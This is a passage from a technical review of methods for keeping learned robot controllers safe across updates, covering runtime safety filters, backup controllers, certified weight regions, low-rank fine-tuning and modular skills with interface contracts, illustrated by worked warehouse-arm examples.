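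The zero success rate is weak evidence that the shield would stop a competent robot. On the five one-armed tasks, the rate was also zero with the shield off, and four of those tasks used skills with random weights, which had no real chance of success. Success fell only on the two-armed task, from 2.0% to 0.0%, a difference of one attempt out of 50. The experiment therefore can't show how much the shield reduced success. The shield also discarded most of the commands, which is better evidence that it would have stopped a competent robot.

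In an earlier run with a different fault, the software never passed the hand's real position to the shield, so the shield checked the point (0, 0, 0) at every step. That point lay inside the forbidden zone, so the shield blocked everything. Qin and colleagues didn't notice at first because their test recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time but not whether the robot finished its task. They conclude that a test of this kind gives a perfect score to a guard that disables the robot.

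They suggest checking that the guard lets a known good movement through and that the position it receives matches the one the simulator reports. These two simple checks would have caught the faults. A fair score should also come from a controller that can do the task, and include the rates of violation and task success with the guard on and off, and the share of commands that the guard changed. Otherwise a maker might tighten the guard after every incident and see better figures each time while the machine becomes useless, and its owner may well then switch the guard off.

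*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) comes closer to this standard. It tests a filter that looks ahead in a simulator before letting a VLA act, and it reports changes in both task success and safety. With an exact simulator, the filter increased the share of safe runs in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one set of 500 paired runs, the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, as the filter made 122 unsafe runs safe and 7 safe runs unsafe. More than a third of these guarded runs were still unsafe, even with a simulator more accurate than any real robot has.

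### Does a fixed guard make any update safe?

The case for relying on a fixed guard has four premises:

1. Engineers can express the hazard as a condition on quantities that sensors can measure.
2. The sensors measure those quantities accurately and in time.
3. The guard's model of the machine matches the real machine.
4. The backup works from every state that the guard lets the machine reach.

If all four premises are true, the machine stays clear of the hazard whatever commands an updated controller sends. The argument is valid, and none of its premises is about the controller's weights, so a maker could retrain every night and keep the same guarantee. The audience tested this guarantee on the pendulum. The doubts are about whether the premises stay true after an update.

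Walls, joint limits and speeds are easy to express in a guard, but many regressions are hard to express. A guard that caps the grip at the 16 newtons that plastic-wrapped parcels need would allow the excess grip on cardboard boxes in the forgetting example, unless it could tell the two kinds of parcel apart. A guard on distance and speed would also miss an arm that started dropping twice as many parcels. Engineers can add hazards to the guard's list as they discover them, and they can leave dropped parcels to release tests, but the guarantee still covers only the hazards on the list.

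**The sensors.** A filter needs up-to-date estimates of the machine's state, with justified bounds on their error, as Gao and colleagues point out. At 2 m/s, a machine would travel 10 cm during the 50-millisecond camera delay in the security-patch example, using up the whole margin in the braking example. On the two-armed robot, the shield of Qin and colleagues monitored only one arm and removed just 34.9% of the violations.

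Road driving makes this premise harder to satisfy. "Stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out" is a simple rule, but the guard has to recognise the stop arm. If it uses the same learned vision model as the controller, an update to that model also changes what the guard detects, and a single vision error can affect both. Redundant copies don't solve this, because learned components often share design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends Simplex from control to perception, notes. Gao and colleagues add that a failure in shared power, memory or processor scheduling can disable the controller and its safeguards together.

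**The model of the machine.** The heavier load made this premise false. Smaller mismatches between the model and the machine usually weaken the guarantee less. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that when disturbances act on a machine, the guarantee holds for a relaxed version of the safe set. An arm that should stay 10 cm from a wall might then come within 7 cm. Engineers can allow for that if they know how large the disturbances are. A larger change puts the machine outside the guard's operating domain. According to *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), the guard keeps the machine safe within that domain whatever the controller does, but it continues to act outside the domain without any guarantee.

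An update that leaves the weights alone can therefore be more dangerous than one that changes them. If the owner permits heavier parcels, every premise behind the guard needs rechecking, even though the learned controller is the same. Retraining on the same parcels in the same warehouse leaves the premises mostly intact, but it can still expose an old error, because the new controller may move the arm into a part of the workspace where the guard was always wrong and the old controller never went.

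Stopping is a good backup for a robot arm above a parcel bin but a bad one for a drone in flight, and a car that stops in a freeway lane may still be hit. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) requires a backup to bring the machine into a known safe set within a fixed time, without leaving the safe states on the way, and then keep it in that set.

One method that the review covers, model predictive shielding, simulates the learned controller for one more control step and the backup after that. If the simulated path stays safe, the learned command goes through. Another method, gatekeeper, looks for the longest time the learned controller can run before the backup must take over. It accepts the learned command in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in others. But because both methods check whether the backup could still keep the machine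 safe, they can override a learned controller that would have stayed safe by itself. Kim and colleagues identify this as a common reason why these filters are too cautious.

The guard may also fail to find a correction. Limits on the motors can conflict with the safety condition, so that no permitted command satisfies it. The calculation may also finish too late for the control cycle. Jäger and colleagues list both among the weaknesses of filters that solve an optimisation problem at every step. A guard needs a prepared response for these cases, and engineers have to test that response too.

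### Guards that adapt

In the braking example, the guard could use a force sensor in the wrist to weigh each parcel and compute the braking rate from the result. It would then use 3 m/s² for the heavy parcel and require 0.67 m. The guarantee would still depend on the sensor and the formula being right, but that is a better assumption than that the load never changes. Researchers have worked out a theory for such cases, and *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) treats adaptive barrier functions as one of two main variations on the basic method.

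Jäger and colleagues adapt the guard without letting it learn. Before release, they divide the possible operating conditions into small ranges and certify, for each range, the states from which a backup controller can recover. While the machine runs, the guard combines the certified results that fit the current conditions, and it can also choose among several backup controllers. They tested this on a wheeled robot following a path under a controller trained by imitation. The guard's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. The guard's behaviour can change only within results that engineers checked before release, so an inspector can check them too.

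*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* adds a monitor that estimates how far the controller can be trusted on the current input, and the filter becomes more cautious when the estimate is low. Every filter setting is safe inside the operating domain, so a poor estimate there reduces only performance. Outside the domain, extra caution may not be enough.

*FAITH* (2026) learns the filter by training it alongside the controller on stored experience, which includes earlier unsafe and near-unsafe moments. The finished system contains both. This is attractive for machines with so many moving parts that nobody can write down a good *h*. But the filter is then a second learned model, and training can change it in unintended ways, just as it can change the controller. If one update delivers a new controller and a new filter together, the argument for a fixed guard no longer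 applies, and the filter needs its own release tests. It also matters who is allowed to change a guard's settings once they can be changed.

### When the guard intervenes often

A guard does little harm when it rarely acts, but it causes problems when it acts often. Close to the edge of the safe set, small movements can switch the correction on and off many times a second. This switching, called chattering, makes movements jerky and wears out the motors. Simplex has a similar problem when control switches back and forth between the learned controller and the backup.

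A guard reduces performance less if the controller learns with it in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that if the filter is permissive enough, a policy that is optimal with the filter in place does as well in the long run as the best safe policy. In simulated tests, policies trained with the filter committed no violations during training, and their final scores matched or beat those of policies trained without one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses one filter for both training and service, so the policy learns to choose movements that don't trigger unnecessary overrides. Updates can undo this, for example if a customer fine-tunes the arm on 80 demonstrations without the guard and teaches it movements that the guard then keeps interrupting.

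The guard's interventions can also serve as training data. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a guard looks several steps ahead and overrides the learned controller when it predicts a violation. The basic repair method runs the controller with the guard and records each state with the command that reached the machine. It then fine-tunes the controller to reproduce those commands and repeats, keeping all earlier records, until the guard no longer intervenes or a set number of rounds has passed. The method needs the controller's weights but not its original training data.

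Repair is also an update, so it can cause forgetting like any other fine-tuning. The researchers therefore developed a second method, which looks for safe movements as close as possible to those the original controller would have made, then trains on them. They report that in tests, including simulated driving, this method works even when the guard has only an approximate model of the machine.

Fewer interventions also save time. In the set-up of Zhou, Gao and colleagues, the guard simulates the controller for several steps, checks whether a safe continuation exists, and computes a replacement if there is none. Suppose the controller takes 3 milliseconds per command, the guard simulates 10 steps, and the check and the replacement take 10 milliseconds each. An intervention then takes 50 milliseconds, which is one full cycle at twenty commands a second. If an update installs a larger model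 that needs 4 milliseconds per command, the total rises to 60 milliseconds and the guard misses its deadline, even though the guard itself is unchanged.

A repaired controller also inherits the guard's mistakes. If the guard in the braking example wrongly assumes the arm can brake at 4 m/s², the repaired controller learns to start braking half a metre from the wall. The guard then stops intervening, but a heavily loaded arm still hits the wall at 1 m/s. A low intervention count is reassuring only if someone has checked the guard's assumptions against the machine's current condition.

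A rising number of interventions deserves attention even when there have been no accidents, because a guard can hide a worsening controller. Suppose the guard intervenes 5 times an hour and fails once in every 10,000 interventions. The arm then has an accident about once in 2,000 hours. If an update makes the controller worse and the guard has to intervene 50 times an hour, the arm has an accident about once in 200 hours. Over a 100-hour trial, the updated arm would still have a 60% chance of no accident, but the number of interventions would have grown from about 500 to about 5,000. The maker would see the regression in the intervention count long before it showed up in the accident record, provided that the guard logs each intervention together with the task. Without the task, nobody could tell whether the controller had become worse or had started on harder work.

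## Limiting which weights may change and how far

A guard that corrects more and more commands protects the machine, but it does not stop the controller from getting worse. Another approach is to restrict the update itself by freezing most of the weights or keeping each one within fixed bounds. In a control loop, a small change to a weight can have a large effect, so allowing only small changes may not be enough.

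Suppose a hand is *x* millimetres from its target, and the controller has a single weight, *k*. In each cycle it moves the hand towards the target by *k* times the error, so

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*) = (1 − *k*)·*x*(*t*)

With *k* = 1 the hand arrives in one cycle. With *k* = 1.9 it overshoots and ends up nine-tenths as far away on the other side, so the error shrinks by a tenth each cycle and 1 mm falls to 0.12 mm after 20 cycles. With *k* = 2.1 it overshoots slightly further, so the error grows by a tenth each cycle and 1 mm becomes 6.7 mm after 20 cycles. On any single recorded image, the versions with *k* = 1.9 and *k* = 2.1 give commands in the same direction that differ by about a tenth. An update from 1.0 to 1.8 changes the weight four times as much as one from 1.9 to 2.1, but the error still dies out because *k* stays below 2.

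*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) points out that switching between two stable versions of a controller can also make a machine unstable. Suppose a machine has two errors, *x* and *y*. In each cycle, version A sets *x* to *x*/2 + 2*y* and halves *y*, while version B halves *x* and sets *y* to *y*/2 + 2*x*. Both errors die out under either version alone, but if the machine alternates between the versions every cycle, the errors grow about 4.5-fold every two cycles.

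Few makers would send updates several times a second, but a controller that learns on the machine might change that often. Saccani and colleagues restrict such changes by limiting each controller's gain, which is the most it can amplify the signals it receives. They derive conditions on the gain under which a new controller may take over, either at scheduled times or when the machine's state permits, so that the loop stays stable after any number of updates. The proof holds even if the new controller performs poorly, so training can stop early without risking stability.

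### Freezing most of the network

Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology, shows why engineers may prefer to adapt only a few numbers. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, used a neural network to estimate the force of the wind on the drone, and a conventional controller compensated for that force. The estimate is

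*f̂* = φ(*x*)·*a*

where φ is the network, *x* is what the drone measures about its own motion, and *a* is a set of coefficients. The researchers trained φ on 12 minutes of flight, two minutes at each of six wind speeds, with a method that leaves everything specific to one wind to the coefficients. In flight φ stays frozen and only *a* changes.

The drone flew a figure of eight in a wind of 43.6 km/h, about twice the strongest wind in the training data. Its mean position error was 8.7 cm, compared with 21.6 cm for a conventional controller and 10.1 cm for the better of two existing adaptive ones. With a network trained on a different drone, the error was 9.4 cm.

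O'Connell and colleagues argue that adapting the whole network would be too slow for the drone's computer and could produce unpredictable outputs that destabilise flight. Because the force estimate is linear in *a*, they could use established adaptive control theory to prove that the tracking error shrinks exponentially, with some tolerance for imperfect learning. The frozen network φ also limits what the drone can learn. If ice on the rotors produced forces that φ could not represent, no choice of *a* would describe them.

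The adjustable numbers need not sit in the last layer. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) adapts a network that predicts a robot's motion, and places one small matrix in every layer. For a layer with weights *W*, the adapted weights are

*W* + *U*Σ*PV*ᵀ

where *U*, Σ and *V* contain the directions in which the layer acts most strongly. They stay frozen, and only the *p* × *p* matrix *P* changes, starting from zero. With *p* = 8 and four layers, for instance, learning can alter only 256 numbers.

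Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) applies a similar idea to the large models that control robot arms. It freezes a layer's weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. The rank *r*, the smaller dimension of these matrices, limits how many independent directions the change can take. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank of 32 means 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

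Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested how freezing weights during fine-tuning affects a real robot's performance. They trained the model π₀ to do four assembly tasks on an industrial arm, such as inserting a bolt and pressing a bearing into its housing, with 200 demonstrations of each. They scored the share of each task's steps that the arm completed, averaged over 20 attempts per task. The original model scored zero, and full fine-tuning scored 0.76. LoRA at rank 32 scored within two percentage points of full fine-tuning and needed much less memory, so a factory could run the training on one consumer graphics card.

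In that version, however, training could change every weight in the vision encoder, which turns camera images into numbers for the rest of the model. About 15% of the model's weights were therefore trainable. Freezing the encoder lowered the score to 0.14, and adapting it with LoRA gave only 0.43. Freezing the whole vision and language part and fully training only the part that produces movements gave 0.15. The model had to adapt its image processing to the new workplace as well as its movements.

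Ferchau and colleagues also found that a rank of 32 could reproduce only 37% to 57% of the changes that full fine-tuning made to the language and movement parts, by a measure based on squared size. Yet the robot did about as well with the rank limited to 32 as after full fine-tuning. Much of what unrestricted training changes may therefore be unnecessary, which is a good reason to restrict it. The tests covered only the four new tasks, so they don't show whether the restriction protected old skills.

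Freezing some weights doesn't by itself protect existing skills. In the forgetting example, the two-weight grasping skill set the grip force to *w*₁ × mass + *w*₂ × slipperiness, with *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0. If the warehouse freezes *w*₁ and trains on the plastic-wrapped parcels, *w*₂ rises from 0 to 6, and cardboard boxes still get the right force. If it freezes *w*₂ instead, *w*₁ rises by the same amount, from 10 to 16, and cardboard boxes get 60% too much force.

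Other methods limit the distance instead. *PriorVLA* (2026) includes one of them, RETAIN, in a comparison of ways to adapt robot models. RETAIN lets training run freely and then moves only part of the way from the old weights to the new ones:

θ = (1 − α)θ_old + α θ_new

When the warehouse trained both weights freely on the plastic-wrapped parcels, the weights ended at 13 and 3. Moving them only halfway gives 11.5 and 1.5. A cardboard box then gets 11.5 newtons instead of 10, and a plastic-wrapped parcel gets 13 instead of 16, so neither gets the right force. A penalty on large changes, like the one Lee and colleagues used on their robot arms, makes harmful changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. To rule them out, engineers have to know before training starts which weights are acceptable.

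### Certified weight regions

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a region of weights within which the model provably keeps its performance on an old task. Let φ(θ′, *x*, *y*) measure how badly a model with weights θ′ does on an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*. In their experiments the average of φ is one minus the accuracy. A connected region *T* that contains the current weights θ is a locally invariant domain if

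E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in *T*

where E is the average over the old task and δ is the worst acceptable score. The guarantee covers every point in the region, so it holds whatever data or training method produced the update. The region that contains only the current weights also satisfies the definition but permits no update, so the aim is to find the largest one.

**One weight.** Suppose the grasping skill sets the grip to *w* × mass, with *w* = 10, and a 1 kg cardboard box must get between 9 and 11 newtons. The region is 9 ≤ *w* ≤ 11. The warehouse trains on plastic-wrapped parcels, and training proposes *w* = 16. The update rule clamps the weight, meaning that it replaces any value outside the region with the nearest value inside:

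*w* ← min(max(*w*, 9), 11)

The result is *w* = 11. Cardboard boxes remain within their limits, but the new parcels still slip because they get 11 newtons instead of 16. The region protects performance on the old task but doesn't guarantee success on the new one.

With the second weight restored, the region becomes 9 ≤ *w*₁ ≤ 11 with no limit on *w*₂, because *w*₂ doesn't affect cardboard. The result now depends on when the warehouse clamps the weights. If it trains freely to 13 and 3 and clamps at the end, it gets 11 and 3, which is 14 newtons for a plastic-wrapped parcel. If it clamps after every training step, *w*₁ stops at 11 while *w*₂ keeps rising to 5, and the parcel gets its 16 newtons. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues clamp after every step, a method called projected gradient descent.

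The region of weights that keeps an example correct can't be found by inspecting a real network, so the researchers calculate with ranges. They give each weight a lower and an upper limit, which together form a box, and compute the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 2 and 3, their product lies between 1.8 and 3.3. At the last layer, they compare the lowest possible score for the correct answer with the highest possible score for every other answer. If the correct answer's score is still higher, the network gets this example right with any weights in the box. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

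**Enlarging the box.** The search for a large box maximises

|*T*| + λ(δ − *b*(*T*))

Here |*T*| is the size of the box, *b*(*T*) is the computed bound on its worst average score, and λ ≥ 0 is a penalty weight. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the limits on each weight to increase the total and updating λ, which it raises when the bound exceeds δ and lowers when the bound is below δ. Because each prediction is either right or wrong, accuracy changes in jumps and is unsuitable for gradient methods, so the search uses a smooth substitute. The researchers then check the finished box with the true accuracy.

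The search kept enlarging the boxes by giving more freedom to weights that hardly affected the output, while keeping the weights that the next task needed almost frozen. The largest boxes were therefore not the most useful, so the researchers saved boxes at intervals during the search and stopped it early.

**Limited data.** The definition refers to an average over all possible examples, but engineers have only a sample. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the worst average score over the box, measured on *N* examples, has to satisfy

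measured score ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2*N*)

for the guarantee to hold with confidence 1 − β. To certify 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, the box needs a worst-case accuracy of 93.9% on 1,000 examples, or 91.2% on 10,000. The examples must be independent random draws from the old task. Consecutive frames from a robot's camera are not, since 1,000 of them cover only 50 seconds at twenty a second and mostly show the same parcels.

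**Several tasks.** When a model learns one task after another, each task gets its own box, and the next update must stay inside all of them. In the one-weight example, suppose a second product needs between 10.5 and 12 newtons. The permitted range narrows to 10.5–11. The skill can't then learn a third product that needs 8 to 10 newtons, because no value suits all three. The permitted region can only shrink unless the engineers keep some old data, which lets them compute a new box around the current weights.

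### Results on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that learned handwritten digits two at a time. Over 100 runs, the method performed about as well as established methods for reducing forgetting, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy on earlier digits. InterContiNet, an earlier method with such guarantees, tended to produce boxes so narrow that the network could hardly learn. All the methods lost accuracy when the network had to tell apart every digit it had seen so far.

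On small photographs, the researchers updated only the final part of an already trained network. In one setting, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than what methods without guarantees achieved, which is unsurprising because a guarantee must hold even for the worst weights in the box.

For text, they put a single trainable layer on top of each of several frozen language models. They trained it to recognise hate speech in one collection of comments, then updated it on five others. The updates sometimes lost some accuracy on the new collection, but accuracy on the first stayed above a guaranteed minimum that was high enough to be useful. Results were similar when they trained the layer to judge the sentiment of English reviews and updated it on reviews in other languages.

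Choosing which weights to freeze worked much better with a sample of the next task. In a test on digits, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box. It reached 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the weights, using a small sample of the second task to decide which to leave free. Without the sample, no choice of frozen weights got beyond about 39%. A warehouse that knows it will soon handle plastic-wrapped parcels could therefore use a sample of them to choose which weights to leave free, but it can't do this for a product nobody expects.

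The main weakness is that the computed ranges become too wide in deep networks. Suppose a neuron outputs a value between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on a weight in the box. The next layer copies this value into two neurons, and the last layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the range calculation treats the copies as independent and gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and letting the weights in an early layer vary affects the ranges in all the later ones. The search therefore keeps the early layers nearly frozen. The photograph and text experiments largely avoided this problem by certifying only the final part of the model.

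This is a serious obstacle for robots that steer by camera, whose vision encoder is at the front of the model. When Ferchau and colleagues froze the encoder, the robot lost most of its ability to learn its new tasks. When they restricted the encoder with LoRA instead, the robot still lost a good part of that ability.

### What a control loop adds

Control differs from sorting images in ways that the guarantee doesn't cover. At twenty commands a second, an average accuracy of 99% allows a wrong command every five seconds. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed collection of examples, while a changed controller moves the machine into situations that the collection doesn't contain. Finally, it treats each answer separately, and a rule that does the same, such as requiring every command to stay within 11% of the old one, would accept the update from *k* = 1.9 to *k* = 2.1.

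A guarantee for a loop needs a condition that links each state to the next. Engineers often use a Lyapunov function *V*, which measures how far the machine is from its goal and must fall in every cycle. In the example, *V* can be *x*², which falls by 19% per cycle with *k* = 1.9 and rises by 21% with *k* = 2.1. Because *V* falls for every *k* between 0 and 2, a maker could certify the region 0.1 ≤ *k* ≤ 1.9 and clamp a proposed *k* of 2.1 to 1.9.

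The certification of that region depends on how accurately the machine is modeled. If a new gear makes the hand move 10% further than commanded, the error after each cycle becomes (1 − 1.1*k*)·*x*. With *k* = 1.9, the error grows by 9% a cycle, even though the weight never left its certified region. A fixed guard failed in the same way when the arm's load grew.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified regions to controllers that choose among a few possible actions. Engineers supply a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. The program lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, then searches for a range for each weight within which the controller chooses a safe action in all of those states. Because the list is complete, the method needs no correction for limited data and doesn't depend on which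 states the updated controller visits.

The network gives each action a probability, and the machine takes the most probable one. If two actions in a state are safe and together have more than two-thirds of the probability, at least one of them has more than a third. All the unsafe actions together have less than a third, so the machine must choose a safe action. For *M* safe actions, it is enough for their total probability to exceed *M*/(1 + *M*), a condition smooth enough for the search to use.

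In one test, a simulated agent learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then learned a second lake with the holes in different places. After unrestricted training on the second lake, only 10% of its journeys across the first were safe. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, raised this to 60%. With the certified box, every journey across the first lake was safe, and the agent still reached the goal on the second lake every time. On a larger lake, the agent trained with the box did slightly worse at the new task than the unprotected versions.

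The lake had only 16 squares, and the agent could stop on any of them. A warehouse arm's camera can produce far more images than anyone could list, and momentum can leave the arm unable to stop in time even when no single action has looked unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues state that their method covers only finite sets of states and actions, and that its bounds may become too cautious for larger networks.

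*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) deals with continuous movement and does without the complete list. The method starts from a simple backup controller with a known Lyapunov function *V* and adds a neural network whose output is zero at first, so the initial controller behaves exactly like the backup. Each update must keep *V* falling by at least a set fraction of the rate that the backup guarantees. If a training step would break this rule, the method looks for the nearest change that should satisfy it, tests that change on a set of scenarios, and becomes more cautious if any scenario fails.

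They tested this on a simulated mass that slides along a line and learns from a malicious teacher. The method rejected the unsafe updates and still learned what it safely could. If one version is safe and every later update preserves safety, all later versions are safe too. But the check covers only a chosen set of scenarios, so it could accept an update that is unsafe in a situation outside that set. It also relies on recent updates to estimate how fast safety changes with the weights. Josifovski and colleagues adapt their robots using training in varied simulations, safe reinforcement learning and protection against forgetting. Their evidence that this works is experimental, and they give no comparable proof of safety.

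### Reusing a safety proof after a change

It would save much work if a maker could keep most of an existing proof when something changes. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, do this when a new, lasting obstacle appears after release. Their proof is a function *B* of the machine's state, which a neural network computes. It is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one, and in all other states it must satisfy

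*B*(next state) ≤ λ*B*(current state)

with λ between 0 and 1. Once *B* is zero or negative it therefore stays so, and the machine never becomes unsafe.

A new obstacle invalidates the proof, because *B* may be negative inside it. The method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the controller and *B* unchanged outside. Inside, it first tries the repair that needs the least computation, which is to keep the controller and recalculate only the last layer of *B*. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. If that fails, the method also adjusts the controller within the box, and if that also fails, it retrains both there. It then checks that the machine can enter and leave the box without invalidating the proof.

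The method succeeded on four simulated problems with five new obstacles each. Retraining everything from scratch finished within two hours in only three cases, and in those cases the repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The longest repair took about 16 minutes, and later repairs often took under 30 seconds. After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than before.

Lv and colleagues also compared the repair with a guard. Over 200 runs on one problem with three obstacles, the guard intervened 1,354 times and used 573 seconds of computing time, while the repair used 96 seconds. The repaired controller succeeded in every run, and the guarded controller succeeded in 97% of runs.

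These are small problems, such as swinging up a pendulum, and the proof relies on checking a grid of states. A pendulum's state is two numbers, so a grid with 100 points for each has 10,000 states. An arm with six joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, so a grid of the same resolution would have 10²⁴ states. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) avoids such a grid by checking the proof while the machine runs, and only for the states it is about to reach. The check doesn't need access to the controller, so an update to the controller doesn't invalidate it. It was designed to detect when the machine approaches a region where the proof fails, and was tested on a satellite rendezvous.

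In other cases the proof fails because the model of the machine is wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) introduces verification-preserving updates, which change the model and produce a new proof for it. The model contains equations for how the machine moves, a program that selects the permitted commands, and a safety condition, and a computer can check the proof. For the arm whose load rose from 30 to 40 kg, the update would replace a braking rate of 4 m/s² with 3, derive the longer stopping distance, and prove again that the arm can't hit the wall.

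If engineers don't know which model of the machine's movement will be right, they can prepare several before release. The learning controller may then take only actions that are safe under all of them. Whenever the machine's movement contradicts a model, the system discards that model, and more actions become available. If the arm might brake at 3 or 4 m/s², it must allow 0.67 m to stop from 2 m/s. Once its movement shows that 3 is wrong, 0.5 m is enough. One version of the algorithm favours actions that could rule out a model. The safety guarantee holds only if one of the models is correct. With a load of 60 kg, the arm would brake at 2 m/s² and need 1 m to stop, which neither model allows for. This method limits the controller's actions, so its weights can change freely.

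Engineers can also write the safety condition into the training problem. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) does this for a lower-leg prosthesis controller. The algorithm looks for new weights that minimise the original training error while satisfying formal safety constraints. It solves this as a mixed-integer quadratic programme, which minimises a squared error under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. These whole-number variables typically record whether each neuron is on or off. In the grasping example, the warehouse could minimise the error on plastic-wrapped parcels while requiring that a 1 kg cardboard box gets between 9 and 11 newtons.

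This method restricts what the controller does instead of the values of its weights, so it doesn't exclude harmless weights merely because they fall outside a box. But it has to solve the problem again for each update, whereas a certified region can be reused for many, and the number of possible on-off combinations grows rapidly with network size. A companion paper, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023), also verifies that the repaired controller is locally safe, but this guarantee doesn't cover every input the prosthesis might meet. A proof about the whole loop would also need a model of the wearer, and the interaction between wearer and device is hard to model.

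## Limiting updates to replaceable parts

Restricting which weights an update may change is hard in a large network because every task uses the same weights. Engineers can instead divide a controller into modules with separate weights, so that retraining one does not change the weights of the others. The modules still affect one another through the data they exchange and the objects they handle, so the division protects old behaviour only if engineers specify the conditions each module must maintain for the others.

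### The interface contract

The warehouse arm's planner calls a grasping skill to lift a parcel out of the bin and a placing skill to lay it on the belt. Qin and colleagues define a version of a module by its learned parameters, its input and output interfaces, and a description of what the module does and when it applies. An update replaces the parameters and keeps the interfaces.

An interface only lists inputs and outputs. An interface contract adds permitted ranges, timing, and the conditions under which the module takes control and hands it back. For the grasping skill, it might look like this:

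| Part of the contract | Grasping skill | Possible failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera image at most 60 ms old, joint angles, planner's instruction | A slower camera driver makes the hand arrive late |
| Outputs | Up to 25 mm of hand movement per command, grip of 5 to 20 newtons | A new version crushes a box |
| Timing | One command every 50 ms; the arm holds still after 100 ms without one | A larger model answers late and the arm carries on with an old command |
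| Start | Gripper empty, parcel in view | The planner calls the skill while the hand is full |
| End | Parcel 10 cm above the bin, or 10 seconds gone | Another skill takes over in the middle of a lift |
| Result | Parcel held within 4 cm of its centre | The placing skill receives parcels that tilt |

Software can check most of the first three rows automatically. The last three describe the physical world, so checking them takes sensors and trials. Of these, the result is the easiest to leave out. For example, an old grasping skill might happen to grip every parcel within 2 cm of its centre without anyone writing this down, and the placing skill might learn only from parcels gripped this way. A new grasping skill then lifts more parcels but grips some of them 7 cm off centre. A 1 kg parcel now twists the gripper with 0.69 newton-metres instead of at most 0.20, and the unchanged placing skill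 starts dropping parcels. Waymo's new prediction method similarly caused an unchanged feature to move cars past school buses.

A contract also needs code that enforces it. Qin and colleagues' design includes a compatibility check, time limits and a way to recover from errors, but their released code has none of these. It runs each module through a direct function call, so a module that never returned an answer would block the rest of the program.

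### A fixed planner with replaceable skills

Qin and colleagues freeze the planner for as long as the robot is in service and allow updates only to the skills, each of which has a version number. If *J* is the robot's performance and *C* is the set of skill versions in use, they state that

*J*(*t*₁) ≠ *J*(*t*₂) ⇒ *C*(*t*₁) ≠ *C*(*t*₂)

If performance differs between two moments, some skill version must have changed in between, which would make regressions much easier to trace. The design also suits how owners maintain robots, since a grasping skill needs retraining when a new gripper arrives and a navigation skill when the site changes.

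The implication holds only if everything else stays the same. Gripper pads wear down and new kinds of parcel arrive, so performance can change while every version number stays the same. Even when a version did change, that does not prove the new version caused the difference, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

The planner can also change without any training. Qin and colleagues let its memory of past episodes grow because they assumed this memory does not affect which skill the planner selects. That assumption would fail for a language-model planner that reads its notes before choosing, like the one Zhang and colleagues used. To keep such a planner fixed, engineers have to freeze its memory and prompts as well as its weights, or give every change a version number.

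Freezing might also make the robot worse at its job. Qin and colleagues compared a frozen planner with one that kept learning, using the same four skills, and both reached an average best success rate of 55.6% over three training runs. This is weak evidence that freezing doesn't hurt performance, because a fixed timetable, rather than the frozen planner, chose the skills in those tests.

### Four policies and a clock

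That timetable caused the most instructive failure in the study. A simulated two-armed robot had to put a peg into a hole within 500 steps, and an attempt succeeded only if the peg was in place at the last step. The project's documentation described four skills, for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. Qin and colleagues found from the code that these labels had never affected training. Each "skill" was a policy trained separately on the whole task. During tests, a clock passed control from one policy to the next about every 62 steps, going through all four twice.

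The arrangement at first appeared to outperform a single policy, with an average best success rate of 55.6% compared with 13.3%, but its four policies together had received ten times as much training. When Qin and colleagues gave one policy the full training budget, its best success rate averaged 95.0% over the first eight rounds of training, compared with 3.3% for the four clock-based policies.

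The single policy got the peg into the hole in 68.8% of attempts, compared with 28.0% for the rotating policies. Among the attempts that got the peg in, the single policy still had it there at the end in 73.4%, averaged over four training runs, compared with 2.3% for the rotating policies.

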